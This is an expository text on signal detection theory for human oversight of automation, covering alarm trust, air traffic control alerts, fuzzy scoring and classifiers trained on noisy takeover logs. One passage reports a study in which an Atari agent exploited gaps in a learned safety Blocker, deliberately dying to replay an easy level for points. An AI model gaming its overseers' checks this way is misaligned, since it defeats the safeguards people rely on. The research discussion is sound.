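After enough false alarms, people may stop responding even to true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a term Schuler traces to Shlomo Breznitz's work in 1984. In four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that was right between 10 and 90 percent of the times it sounded. Those with the least reliable alarms ignored many of them when they couldn't check whether an alarm was true, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort. Participants again left alarms unanswered when their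 other task became more demanding.

People who can't check whether an alarm is true often respond to about the same share of alarms as are true, so if 70 percent are true, they respond to about 70 percent. James Bliss and colleagues described this pattern, called probability matching, for alarms in 1995. It is a poor strategy even when ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad. In this example, someone who matches is right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70 percent for someone who always responds.

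The waste can be much greater when costs are unequal. Suppose the camera feeds in the running example fail, leaving the controller with only the alarm, which is true 32 percent of the time. Taking over after all 140 alarms costs 95 units, all from false alarms. Taking over after a random 32 percent of them misses about 31 real failures and raises the total cost to about 610 units. If the feeds were working, a controller who took over after 32 percent of alarms might be using the feeds to choose well, so a low response rate alone is not evidence of matching.

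#### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic control provides the best field data. Controllers' radar systems warn them when two aircraft are about to come too close together (a conflict alert) or when one is too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The study matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of what the controllers said.

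| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, near airports | Altitude warnings, en route | Altitude warnings, near airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation, so these figures are weaker evidence of a severe cry-wolf effect than they appear. In many cases there was nothing left to do. About half of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, whose movements were often arranged in advance. Nearly a third of those alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for the controller's response to have ended them.

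Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers in connection with a conflict alert, 67 percent received it before the alert sounded. Controllers who warned pilots about nearby traffic before an alert typically did so about a minute and a half ahead. Those who first warned them after the alert took a median of 78 seconds, and Allendoerfer and colleagues suspect that controllers often waited to see how the situation would develop.

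The contingent-criterion model assumes that the human decides after the alarm, but in these control rooms controllers often decided first. An analyst who counted only actions taken after an alert would give a compliance score of zero to a controller who had resolved every conflict a minute before the alert. In a later paper, *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) argue that standard detection theory gives an incomplete account of this work, because controllers act independently of the alerts or put off acting until they know more.

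In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked directly for cry-wolf behaviour, using the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts to classify each as true or false. Overall, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they neglected true alerts or responded to them more slowly. This is what one would expect if controllers checked the radar picture and dismissed the false alerts.

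Wickens and colleagues see no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms, but Allendoerfer and colleagues want fewer alerts and estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are a nuisance. Their figure is higher partly because it includes correct alerts that gave the controller no useful information. Neither study can rule out a rare, disastrous cry-wolf failure. Allendoerfer and colleagues' wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts included no operational errors, so a problem that arises once in several thousand alerts could easily have been absent.

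### How much of an alarm's value people use

To know how badly people use an alarm, one needs to know how well they could have used it. The contingent rule gives the answer exactly, and Meyer and Kuchar published a shortcut in 2021. As *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives it, the best d' that a supervisor and an alarm with sensitivity d'_A can reach together is roughly

d'(aided) ≈ √(d'² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d' × d'_A)

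The approximation assumes that the designer has chosen the alarm's cut-off to suit the alarm and supervisor as a pair. The alarm in the main example has a d'_A of 2.56, so the formula gives 3.0, close to the 2.95 from the full calculation. The last term under the root accounts for the sensitivity lost when the alarm's evidence is reduced to sound or silence. Without that term, the formula would give 3.25, which the supervisor could reach only if the alarm displayed the strength of its evidence and the supervisor weighted it correctly.

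Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come. They analysed data from 108 participants across three experiments. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without an aid. The two colours were equally common. The aid was right 93 percent of the time (d'_A = 3), and participants knew this. They learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

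Participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent of the time with the aid, but they would have done better still by copying the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' aided d' with the d' that seven ways of combining their judgments with the aid's would have produced.

| Model | How the person uses the aid | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
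|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive source | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion as far as the aid's accuracy warrants | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judgments are "blue" | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | +0.29 |
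| Probability matching | Defers to the aid on 93 percent of trials, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it for rough predictions of aided performance. But participants were probably not matching probabilities, because their criteria differed far less between the aid's "orange" and "blue" judgments than matching would produce.

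In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. People who used this number well could have beaten the best contingent criterion, but participants did no better with it than without it. Awarding points for correct answers in one of these experiments made no clear difference. Deciding how to weight the number against their own evidence can't have been the main difficulty, because equal weights would have done almost as well as ideal ones. Bartlett and McCarley think participants may have ignored the number to save effort.

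Participants may have followed a weak version of the contingent rule. The best criteria were −1.19 after "orange" and 1.19 after "blue", but participants' fitted criteria averaged −0.54 and 0.60, about half the ideal shift. This "sluggish contingent cutoff" account resembles the sluggish beta that people show without an alarm, and it matches earlier results with other aids.

A rival account, the deference model, fitted the data equally well. In this model, each person judges the image without shifting the criterion, then gives in to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. To fit the data, participants' shares had to be spread evenly from almost none to almost all. Bartlett and McCarley thought it implausible that participants would have no common tendency, so they preferred the sluggish criterion. Their preference is reasonable, but the even spread is weak evidence against deference because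 people differ greatly in how much they trust machines.

The accounts differ on which alarm errors a supervisor will catch. A supervisor with a sluggish criterion overrides the alarm when the camera clearly contradicts it, while one who defers is as likely to follow the alarm then as when the picture is doubtful. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared the accounts in two experiments, in which people judged numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting account was a mixture, in which people shifted their criterion on some trials and deferred outright on others.

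The shortfall also depends on how good the aid is relative to the person. In Douer and Meyer's two experiments, people who were poor at a classification task underused an aid that was much better at it than they were. The contingent rule recommends the largest shifts for these people, so shifting too little leaves them furthest from the ideal criterion. All these experiments used simple judgments in which errors had little consequence, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants had only 100 aided trials after practice. A controller with months of experience with one alarm might learn to use it better, or might come to defer to it, in which case the alarm's errors would also appear in the takeover log.

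## When failure is a matter of degree or develops slowly

The basic model assumes that every window is either failing or sound, and that the supervisor judges it from a single reading of the evidence. A delivery robot waiting at a curb can violate both assumptions. Nobody needs to take over if the robot would move off by itself after 5 seconds, but somebody does if it would stand there for 10 minutes, and a delay of 25 seconds falls in between. The evidence also changes while the supervisor watches, because every second without movement makes it more likely that a wheel has caught.

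### Scoring partial failures

*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) uses fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1, to handle failures that are a matter of degree. Its main example is air traffic control. US rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but controllers often act on pairs that are further apart. A pair 8 miles apart among many climbing and descending aircraft may need urgent attention, while a pair 6 miles apart in level flight may not. The paper replaces the 5-mile limit with a function that turns distance into a degree of conflict, s, which is 1 for a collision, 0.9 at 5 miles, 0.5 at 10 miles and about 0 at 20.

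The response can also have a degree, r, such as how confident the controller is that a conflict is coming. Each event is then divided among the four outcomes:

needed takeover = min(s, r)

missed failure = max(s − r, 0)

needless takeover = max(r − s, 0)

rightly left alone = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

The four shares always add up to 1. A takeover is usually all or nothing, so r is either 1 or 0. A takeover then counts as needed to the degree s and needless to the degree 1 − s, while doing nothing counts as a miss to the degree s. An analyst calculates H by dividing the sum of the needed shares by the total of s, and F by dividing the sum of the needless shares by the total of 1 − s.

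Suppose a controller sees six windows of decreasing severity and takes over in the three worst.

| Severity (s) | Takes over? | Needed | Needless | Missed | Rightly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

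The severities add up to 3, so H is 2.4/3, or 0.8. F is 0.6/3, or 0.2, and d' is 1.68. But this controller ranked the windows perfectly. If the analyst had called every window above 0.5 a failure, the controller would have made no errors. The fuzzy score is lower because no yes-or-no action can match a severity of 0.6.

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge this penalty and warn that an operator who happens to get more borderline cases will look worse than one who gets clear ones. They suggest asking operators for confidence ratings. Alternatively, the analyst can set a cut-off for what counts as a failure, score the data as usual, then move the cut-off and score them again. The second method suits takeover logs better because controllers rarely have time to rate their confidence.

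The formula for d' assumes two normal distributions with the same spread, and fuzzy rates may not meet that assumption. Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, tested this by plotting z(H) against z(F) for different criteria. If the assumptions hold, the points form a straight line with a slope of 1. The results supported using the standard formula, and fuzzy scoring gave higher sensitivity than ordinary scoring when the stimuli were ambiguous. In their first experiment, however, people answered on a seven-step scale, so the result is weaker support for applying the formula to all-or-nothing takeovers. Fuzzy scoring can lower d' for such takeovers, as it did for the six windows.

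The function for s could be criticised as arbitrary, though Parasuraman and colleagues reasonably reply that a sharp limit is often arbitrary too. However, a company that adopts a function has to defend a whole curve instead of one number.

### Choosing a standard

People can agree on how to measure the length of a robot's stop, but they may not agree on whether an output is unfair. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) find it straightforward to apply detection theory to inaccurate outputs, but for unfair outputs someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 30 percent of the men who apply and 20 percent of the women. An overseer who thinks the two rates should be equal will object. One who thinks only that equally qualified people should have equal chances may not, if the applicants' qualifications differed.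 Overriding the shortlist could be a hit by one standard and a needless takeover by the other, so nobody can calculate H or F without first choosing between them.

Differences in standards are easy to mistake for differences in caution. Suppose the company tells controllers to free any robot that would otherwise stand still for more than 20 seconds, but one controller thinks 30 seconds is acceptable. Under the company's rule, this controller misses more failures and makes fewer needless takeovers than a colleague who accepts the rule. A controller who accepted the rule but wanted stronger evidence before taking over would produce the same pattern.

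A model with graded severity shows how the two are related. Let x be the severity of a window, here the number of seconds the robot would stand still if nobody acted. The controller judges x with a normally distributed error of spread σ, and takes over when the judged value exceeds a cut-off k. Then

P(takeover | x) = Φ((x − k)/σ)

This is a probit curve, the psychometric curve of the vigilance experiments without the lapses and guesses. The controller takes over with probability 0.5 at x = k and 0.84 at x = k + σ. The basic model uses only two points on the curve. If every sound window had the same severity and every failing window had a severity d'σ higher, the heights of the curve at those two severities would be F and H.

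The curve also shows that H depends on which failures occur. With k = 20 and σ = 6, a controller frees 95 percent of the robots that would stand still for 30 seconds, but only 63 percent of those that would stand still for 22 seconds. If engineers eliminated the longest stops, the controller's H would fall even though k and σ stayed the same.

The cut-off k combines the controller's standard with the controller's caution. Let τ be the severity above which the controller thinks a takeover is warranted, and assume that all severities are about equally common. If the controller judges a stop at m seconds, the probability that it really exceeds τ is Φ((m − τ)/σ). The cost-minimising rule is to take over when this probability exceeds the threshold set by the costs of the two errors, p* = C_N/(C_N + C_M). Solving for m gives the cut-off:

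k = τ + σ × z(p*)

A controller with a 20-second standard who considers both errors equally bad has p* = 0.5, so k is 20. A controller with a 30-second standard who considers a miss 19 times as bad has p* = 0.05. With σ = 6, this controller's k is 30 − 9.9, or about 20. Their takeover logs would be practically identical, although they disagree about what a failure is and how bad it is to miss one.

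Better evidence would distinguish the two controllers, because caution affects k only through σ. If the company showed them recordings informative enough to reduce σ to 1 second, one controller's k would stay at 20 and the other's would rise to about 28. Changing the payoffs would also help, since people who respond to costs should change p* but not τ.

Another test is to have people make the decision themselves instead of checking someone else's. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) did this with pay raises. Participants learned a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a raise. They then reviewed decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those that might be biased. They flagged refusals more readily than raises, with criteria 0.24 to 0.47 apart, while sensitivity differed by only about 0.07. This may suggest that people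 become more suspicious when a decision harms someone.

But in another condition, 243 people decided on the raises without seeing any panel decisions. The researchers gave each case a hidden panel decision and counted a disagreement with it as a flag. The difference in flag rates between refusals and raises was about as large as before. People leaned towards granting a raise in doubtful cases, so they disagreed more often with refusals. The apparent suspicion of harmful decisions therefore seems to have come from a generous standard for granting raises.

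A second effect was that people who reviewed the panel were more willing to flag decisions that fitted the usual picture of discrimination, such as refusing a raise to a woman. When people decided for themselves, they didn't reliably favour women or men, so this effect, unlike the first, probably came from expectations about which decisions were biased. Jakob and colleagues treat both conclusions as suggestive, because the comparison is valid only if people apply the merit rule in the same way when deciding and reviewing.

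A delivery company could use the same method by having its controllers drive robots by hand for a while. A controller who then leaves a robot standing at a clear crossing for 30 seconds probably has a lenient standard.

### A value gap as the evidence

Korkmaz and Bıyık model intervention with a probit curve of this kind, with σ fixed at 1. The evidence x is the difference in value between the supervisor's own action and the one they expect from the robot, since they have to act before seeing what the robot does. The cut-off c is the effort of stepping in.

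In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot has a 10 percent chance of knocking it off. If the jar is glass and its fall would mean a loss of 30 units, the gap is 3. If it is plastic and the loss would be 2 units, the gap is 0.2. With c = 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(2), or 98 percent, for the glass jar and Φ(−0.8), or 21 percent, for the plastic one.

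In the basic model, the robot's movement would be the evidence and the fragility of the jar would lower the criterion. Here both are part of the evidence, and the criterion, c, reflects only the effort of preventing the loss. The two models can produce the same decisions, because comparing the expected loss with that effort is another way of writing the cost-minimising rule. But the two criteria have different meanings, and an engineer who sets c should not treat it as the supervisor's overall caution. A supervisor who stopped caring about broken glass would have a smaller value gap but the same c.

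The model also links the ability to notice trouble to skill at the controls, which is harder to justify, because a clumsy operator can see that a robot is stuck as well as a skilled one can. The link arises because the model assumes that supervisors choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, and measures the value gap by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two actions. Suppose there are only two actions, c is 1, and the supervisor expects the robot to take the worse one. A supervisor who would choose the better action 90 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of taking over, while one who would choose it only 60 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance.

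### Evidence that builds up

Waiting gives a supervisor more evidence but also gives the failure more time to do harm. Psychologists model this trade-off with sequential sampling, in which a person keeps adding up noisy evidence and acts when the total reaches a bound. In each small interval of time the total changes by

change in total = drift + noise

The drift is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and the height of the bound represents caution.

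The basic model is the special case in which a deadline replaces the bound. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes an operator who collects evidence until a fixed time and then checks whether the total is above a threshold. The gap between the average totals for failing and sound windows grows in proportion to time, while the spread of the totals grows with the square root of time, so their ratio, d', also grows with the square root of time. This is the same rule used earlier for divided attention.

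Without a deadline, the supervisor chooses when to act. Suppose evidence drifts up in windows when the automation is failing and down at the same rate in windows when it is working, and that 30 seconds of evidence would give a d' of 2. The next table shows the results for a supervisor who watches continuously and takes over as soon as the accumulated evidence reaches the bound.

| Bound | Average delay of a needed takeover | Failing windows taken over within 30 s | Failing windows taken over within 60 s | Sound windows taken over within 60 s |
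|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 s | 87% | 96% | 35% |
| Medium | 30 s | 67% | 89% | 12% |
| High | 45 s | 43% | 77% | 4% |

The average delays apply when the supervisor can keep watching for as long as necessary, so that every failure eventually leads to a takeover. Being cautious enough to halve the share of sound windows that ever lead to a takeover then adds about 10 seconds to the average delay.

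The length of the window therefore affects how many misses an analyst counts. With 30-second windows, the supervisor with the high bound appears to miss 57 percent of failures, but in more than half of those cases the supervisor takes over within the next 30 seconds. Whether such a late takeover counts as a hit depends on how much damage has already occurred. The fuzzy formulas can handle this if r stands for the share of the harm that the takeover prevents. If a robot blocks a crosswalk and the harm accumulates evenly over a minute, a takeover after 45 seconds prevents a quarter of it. With s = 1 and r = 0.25, the takeover is one-quarter hit and three-quarters miss.

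Parasuraman and colleagues noted in 2000 that psychologists had mostly used sequential sampling for brief, fixed signals, although many real signals, such as the rising temperature of a reactor core, grow over time. Traffic researchers have since modeled some decisions in which the evidence changes over time. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that model how drivers and pedestrians brake, cross, merge, overtake or steer. In nearly all the models, the drift changes as the situation develops. Some let old evidence fade, and others lower the bound over time to represent urgency.

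Several comparisons in the review found that accumulated evidence explains the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on the evidence at each moment. But accumulation models weren't consistently better than other kinds of models, and most publications didn't test their models on new data. Bontje and colleagues also left out takeovers from automated vehicles, so their review makes it plausible that people accumulate evidence before taking over but doesn't test the idea.

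In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied such a model to takeovers that the car hadn't requested. They cite an estimate that drivers make one about every four miles. Their 48 participants first drove a simulator by hand, then rode in a simulated car that followed another under an aggressive or a conservative automated driver. They could switch the automation off at any time, and earned a bonus for arriving safely within three minutes. Participants took over in 34 of 48 automated drives.

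In the model, distrust builds when the automation keeps a different distance or speed from the one the driver would choose, or when the car is running late. The driver takes over when distrust reaches a threshold. Many takeovers happened between 30 and 50 seconds into the drive, as the car was recovering from a slowdown by the car in front.

The fitted drift and threshold tended to rise together, so it is hard to tell whether a particular driver accumulated distrust quickly or needed little of it to act. In the model, a difference in driving style can only add to distrust, so trust never recovers and every driver would take over on a long enough drive. The evidence is the distance between the automation's driving and the driver's own habits, so each driver has a personal standard of failure, and many of these takeovers would be needless by a safety standard.

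*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) mentions a similar model by Huang, in which the drift is the difference between the robot's state and its goal. Evidence accumulates steadily while the robot stays far from its goal, even if no single movement looks wrong.

### Stalled progress as a trigger

Teegavarapu and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on what prompts people to take over from a robot. Eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervised a simulated robot arm. They completed 24 runs while the arm was learning, with about 2,000 attempts at the tasks. At every step, a trained reference controller estimated how close the arm was to finishing the task.

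Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the link between stalled progress and takeovers into a simple rule. The person takes over with probability α if recent progress is below a threshold, and with probability β otherwise. They chose the threshold and the number of past steps that count as recent, up to 32, by fitting the rule to human data, then tested the rule on data they had set aside.

| What the rule looks at | Precision | Recall |
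|---|---|---|
| Recent lack of progress | 0.175 | 0.61 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.45 |
| Nothing (random, at the human rate) | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Precision here is the share of predicted takeovers that people actually made, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

α and β resemble H and F, with stalling in place of failure. If the rule predicts a takeover at every stalled step, the figures in the table imply that people took over in 17.5 percent of stalled steps and about 5 percent of the rest. These rates give a d' of about 0.75. The same calculation for poor current actions gives about 0.28.

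These values measure how closely takeovers follow stalling, not how well people detect failure, because a stalled arm may be about to recover and an arm making progress may be about to drop something. The rates also apply to single steps, and a window contains many. If the chances were independent from step to step, the probability of a takeover would be 85 percent over ten consecutive stalled steps and 38 percent over ten other steps.

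Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that models based on the current state and action misrepresent people. That counts against Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor, who reacts to how far the robot's latest action falls short, and against Korkmaz and Bıyık's value gap if the supervisor calculates it afresh at each step. The conclusion is consistent with the detection model, which requires a quantity that tends to be higher in failing windows and a cut-off on it, but doesn't specify the quantity. Lack of progress can serve as x in the probit curve. It also fits sequential sampling, since progress over the last 20 steps is the sum of 20 small changes. The rule amounts to an accumulator that discards changes older than its look-back period.

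A stricter test would compare takeover rates across stalls of different sizes. If supervisors use a noisy cut-off, they should take over steadily more often as progress gets worse. Under the two-probability rule, the takeover rate should jump once at the threshold and be flat on either side. If the human data showed such a jump, the probit curve would be wrong for these supervisors, even with progress as the evidence.

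The rule's predictions are weak. More than four-fifths of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen, and it missed about two-fifths of the takeovers that did happen. People take a moment to react, which may explain some of the misses. The reference controller's estimate of progress may also differ from what a person could see on the screen. The sample was small, with eight people, although the link with stalled progress appeared in every participant and task. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants understood that as their instruction, it partly explains the link.

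The rule was better at ranking training methods than at predicting individual takeovers. Four people supervised robots that were learning by six different methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Simulated supervisors who followed the progress rule produced exactly the same ranking, while those who intervened in response to poor actions or at random did not. Ranking six methods is a much easier test, but it is the one that matters to engineers who use simulated supervisors to choose a training method.

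#### What people did after taking over

A well-timed takeover can still lead to a poor correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the rest of the task would take, on average, 3.16 times as long after a human action during a takeover as after the best available action. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the figure was 1.91. In 83 percent of the stretches under human control, the arm progressed more slowly than it would have under the reference controller, and in 30 percent it ended up further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

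The comparison may be somewhat harsh on the participants, who steered with a three-dimensional mouse while watching two camera views. They also sometimes had a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side, and an action that suits one plan can score badly under another. Still, the figures do not fit well with a model in which people take over because they have a better action in mind. They are more consistent with people seeing that the robot is getting nowhere but being less sure what to do about it.

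Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore designed their own training method to use corrections as hints about what to try. The robot receives a small bonus for the steps when a person is in control, and it imitates those steps only lightly. The method keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps just before a takeover, because they contain the behaviour that made the person take over.

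## How sensitivity and criterion determine the noise and bias of takeover data

Engineers who treat corrections only as hints still rely on when takeovers happen, so they need to know how often a takeover happens when there is real trouble. That depends on the base rate π of trouble and on the supervisor's hit rate H and needless-takeover rate F. The supervisor's sensitivity and criterion determine H and F.

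### How many takeovers were needed

In a share πH of all windows, the automation would have failed and the supervisor takes over. In a share (1 − π)F, nothing was wrong and the supervisor takes over anyway. Takeover precision, the share of takeovers that were needed, is therefore

takeover precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The windows that the supervisor left alone contain some failures too:

failures among untouched windows = π(1 − H) / [π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

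The table applies both formulas to the supervisor with d' = 2, at the criteria that earlier sections derived from costs and base rates.

| Base rate | c | Best if a missed failure costs | Takeover precision | Failures among untouched windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 19 needless takeovers | 22% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 1 needless takeover | 71% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 199 needless takeovers | 2.6% | 0.09% |
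| 0.5% | 1.17 | 19 needless takeovers | 13% | 0.29% |

When misses are much worse than needless takeovers, most of an optimal supervisor's takeovers are needless. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the optimal supervisor takes over whenever the chance of failure is at least 5 percent, so only about one in 20 of the most doubtful takeovers is needed. At a failure base rate of 5 percent and d' = 2, precision (the share of takeovers that are needed) falls below half once a miss is more than about three times as bad as a needless takeover.

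Low precision is therefore poor evidence of bad supervision. A company that tells its controllers to take over only when they are sure can raise precision from 22 to 71 percent, but the controllers will miss 26 more failures in every 1,000 windows. Better sensitivity raises precision without adding misses. If a miss is still treated as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, precision would be 42 percent at d' = 3 and 69 percent at d' = 4.

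Precision also tends to fall as the robots improve. If the base rate drops to a tenth of its previous value and the supervisor keeps the old criterion, fewer than 3 in 100 takeovers are needed. A supervisor who adjusts the criterion perfectly raises that to only 13 in 100.

### When errors depend only on the true state

Suppose engineers use the log to train a danger classifier, a program that estimates from the robot's sensor readings how likely a takeover is and flags danger when the estimate exceeds one half. Suppose also that the supervisor catches every kind of failing window with the same probability H, and takes over in every kind of sound window with the same probability F. For any given sensor reading,

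P(takeover) = F + (H − F) × P(failure)

The probability of a takeover can then never fall below F or rise above H. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what a classifier learns from labels with errors of this kind. It flags danger when the probability of failure exceeds (½ − F)/(H − F). For d' = 2 this gives:

| c | H | F | Chance of failure at which the classifier starts to flag |
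|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0% (it flags everything) |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 1.47 | 0.32 | 0.007 | never |

At c = 0 the two error rates are equal and the classifier's boundary stays at one half, even though 78 percent of the takeovers are needless. At c = 1.47 the log has better precision, with 71 percent of takeovers needed, but the classifier trained on it never flags anything, because operators take over only 32 percent of the time even when failure is certain.

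The errors at c = 0 are noise, which averages out with more data. At c = 1.47 the boundary is displaced, and more data would not correct this bias, since training on a million more windows would only increase the classifier's confidence that nothing is dangerous.

This bias is easy to repair if engineers know H and F, which they have to estimate separately. Natarajan and colleagues show that the classifier should flag when the probability of a takeover exceeds (H + F)/2, which is 16 percent at c = 1.47. Giving takeovers about five times the weight of untouched windows in training has the same effect. They also describe a second method, which changes the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer during training. If L_fail and L_sound are the losses the classifier would incur if the window were failing or sound, the corrected losses are

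after a takeover: [(1 − F) × L_fail − (1 − H) × L_sound] / (H − F)

after no takeover: [H × L_sound − F × L_fail] / (H − F)

Averaged over the supervisor's errors, these losses equal those that perfect labels would give, but dividing by H − F magnifies chance variation. On an artificial dataset, the two methods reached more than 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels wrong.

#### What survives without knowing the error rates

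One half is the right boundary only if both errors are equally bad. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation (Full Version)*, looked for goals that a learner can pursue without knowing the error rates. One is to minimise balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the rate of needless flags. A classifier does this by flagging every window whose chance of failure exceeds the base rate, π. Substituting π for the chance of failure in the equation above gives F + (H − F)π, the overall takeover rate. The engineers can therefore flag windows whose predicted chance of a takeover exceeds this rate, without knowing π, H or F.

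This rule works well in the running example. The takeover rate is 19 percent at c = 0 and 2.2 percent at c = 1.47, and either threshold corresponds to a 5 percent chance of failure, which is the right point for acting when misses are 19 times as bad as false alarms. But this match is a coincidence. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, the same rule would flag windows with a 0.5 percent chance of failure, although the right threshold would still be 5 percent. Menon and colleagues also show that balanced error is essentially the only such measure with this immunity when the label errors can take any form.

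Ranking survives as well. If one classifier orders windows by danger better than another, it will also score better against the log, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). But both scores shrink towards chance:

AUC against the log − ½ = gap × (true AUC − ½)

Here the gap is takeover precision minus the share of failures among windows without a takeover. For the running example at c = 0, it is 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.92 would have a measured AUC of only 0.59 against that log, and an engineer might well discard it. Against the log at c = 1.47, its measured AUC would be 0.79.

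Noise also increases the amount of data needed to learn from takeovers. For example, finding out whether a weak warning sign is more common in failing windows than in sound ones takes 1/r² times as many windows as it would with a perfect log, where r is the correlation between takeovers and failures. At a base rate of 5 percent, this factor is about 7 at c = 0 and 5 at c = 1.47. At 0.5 percent, it is 59 at c = 0 and 19 at c = 1.17. In both cases the stricter supervisor's log is less noisy, but it is more biased for anyone who flags windows above a threshold of one half.

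#### An early example

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of this kind. For about four and a half hours, two of them watched agents learning to play Atari games and blocked any action they considered catastrophic. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate their decisions and then replaced them. The researchers wanted it to catch every catastrophic action, so they didn't leave its threshold at one half. They advised starting with a very low threshold, which causes many needless blocks, and raising it until the agent could learn the game.

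The agents then caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, an early Blocker failed. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which let it repeat an easy level for more points. The Blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like this. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, and deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

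A few wrong labels did so much damage partly because the agent could choose where to go. Errors that average out over a fixed set of windows may not average out when the agent is rewarded for finding the gaps they leave.

The base-rate problem also arose in Pong, where about one observation in 166 was catastrophic at first, but only about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned. At that later rate, a supervisor who caught every catastrophe but also blocked one sound action in 1,000 would make about 100 needless blocks for every needed one.

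### When errors cluster near the cut-off

Real supervisors are more likely to take over in some failing windows than in others. On the probit curve from the previous section, the chance of a takeover rises with severity and passes one half at the controller's cut-off k.

Suppose the company's limit for a standing robot is again 20 seconds, but one controller's cut-off is 26 seconds, with a judgement error σ of 6 seconds, and stops of every length up to a minute are equally common. If a classifier is given the true severity and fits the probit curve to 1,000 of this controller's windows, it can locate the cut-off with a standard error of about 0.45 seconds, or 0.045 seconds with 100,000 windows. In both cases it puts the boundary at 26 seconds and classifies a robot that would block a crosswalk for 24 seconds as acceptable.

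Sensitivity mainly affects the noise in the estimate, and the criterion mainly affects its bias. Doubling σ makes the estimate about 40 percent less certain but doesn't move the boundary. Changing k does move the boundary, and collecting more data won't correct the shift. The two effects are not fully separate, because a supervisor who weighs the consequences of errors will shift k when the evidence gets worse.

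In the extreme case, if the classifier receives exactly the evidence that the supervisor uses, takeovers jump from never to always at the supervisor's cut-off, and the classifier can predict the log perfectly. The log then contains no noise to indicate that the cut-off might be in the wrong place. A classifier that agrees closely with the log has learned the supervisor's policy, including any reluctance to take over caused by tiredness or fear of blame.

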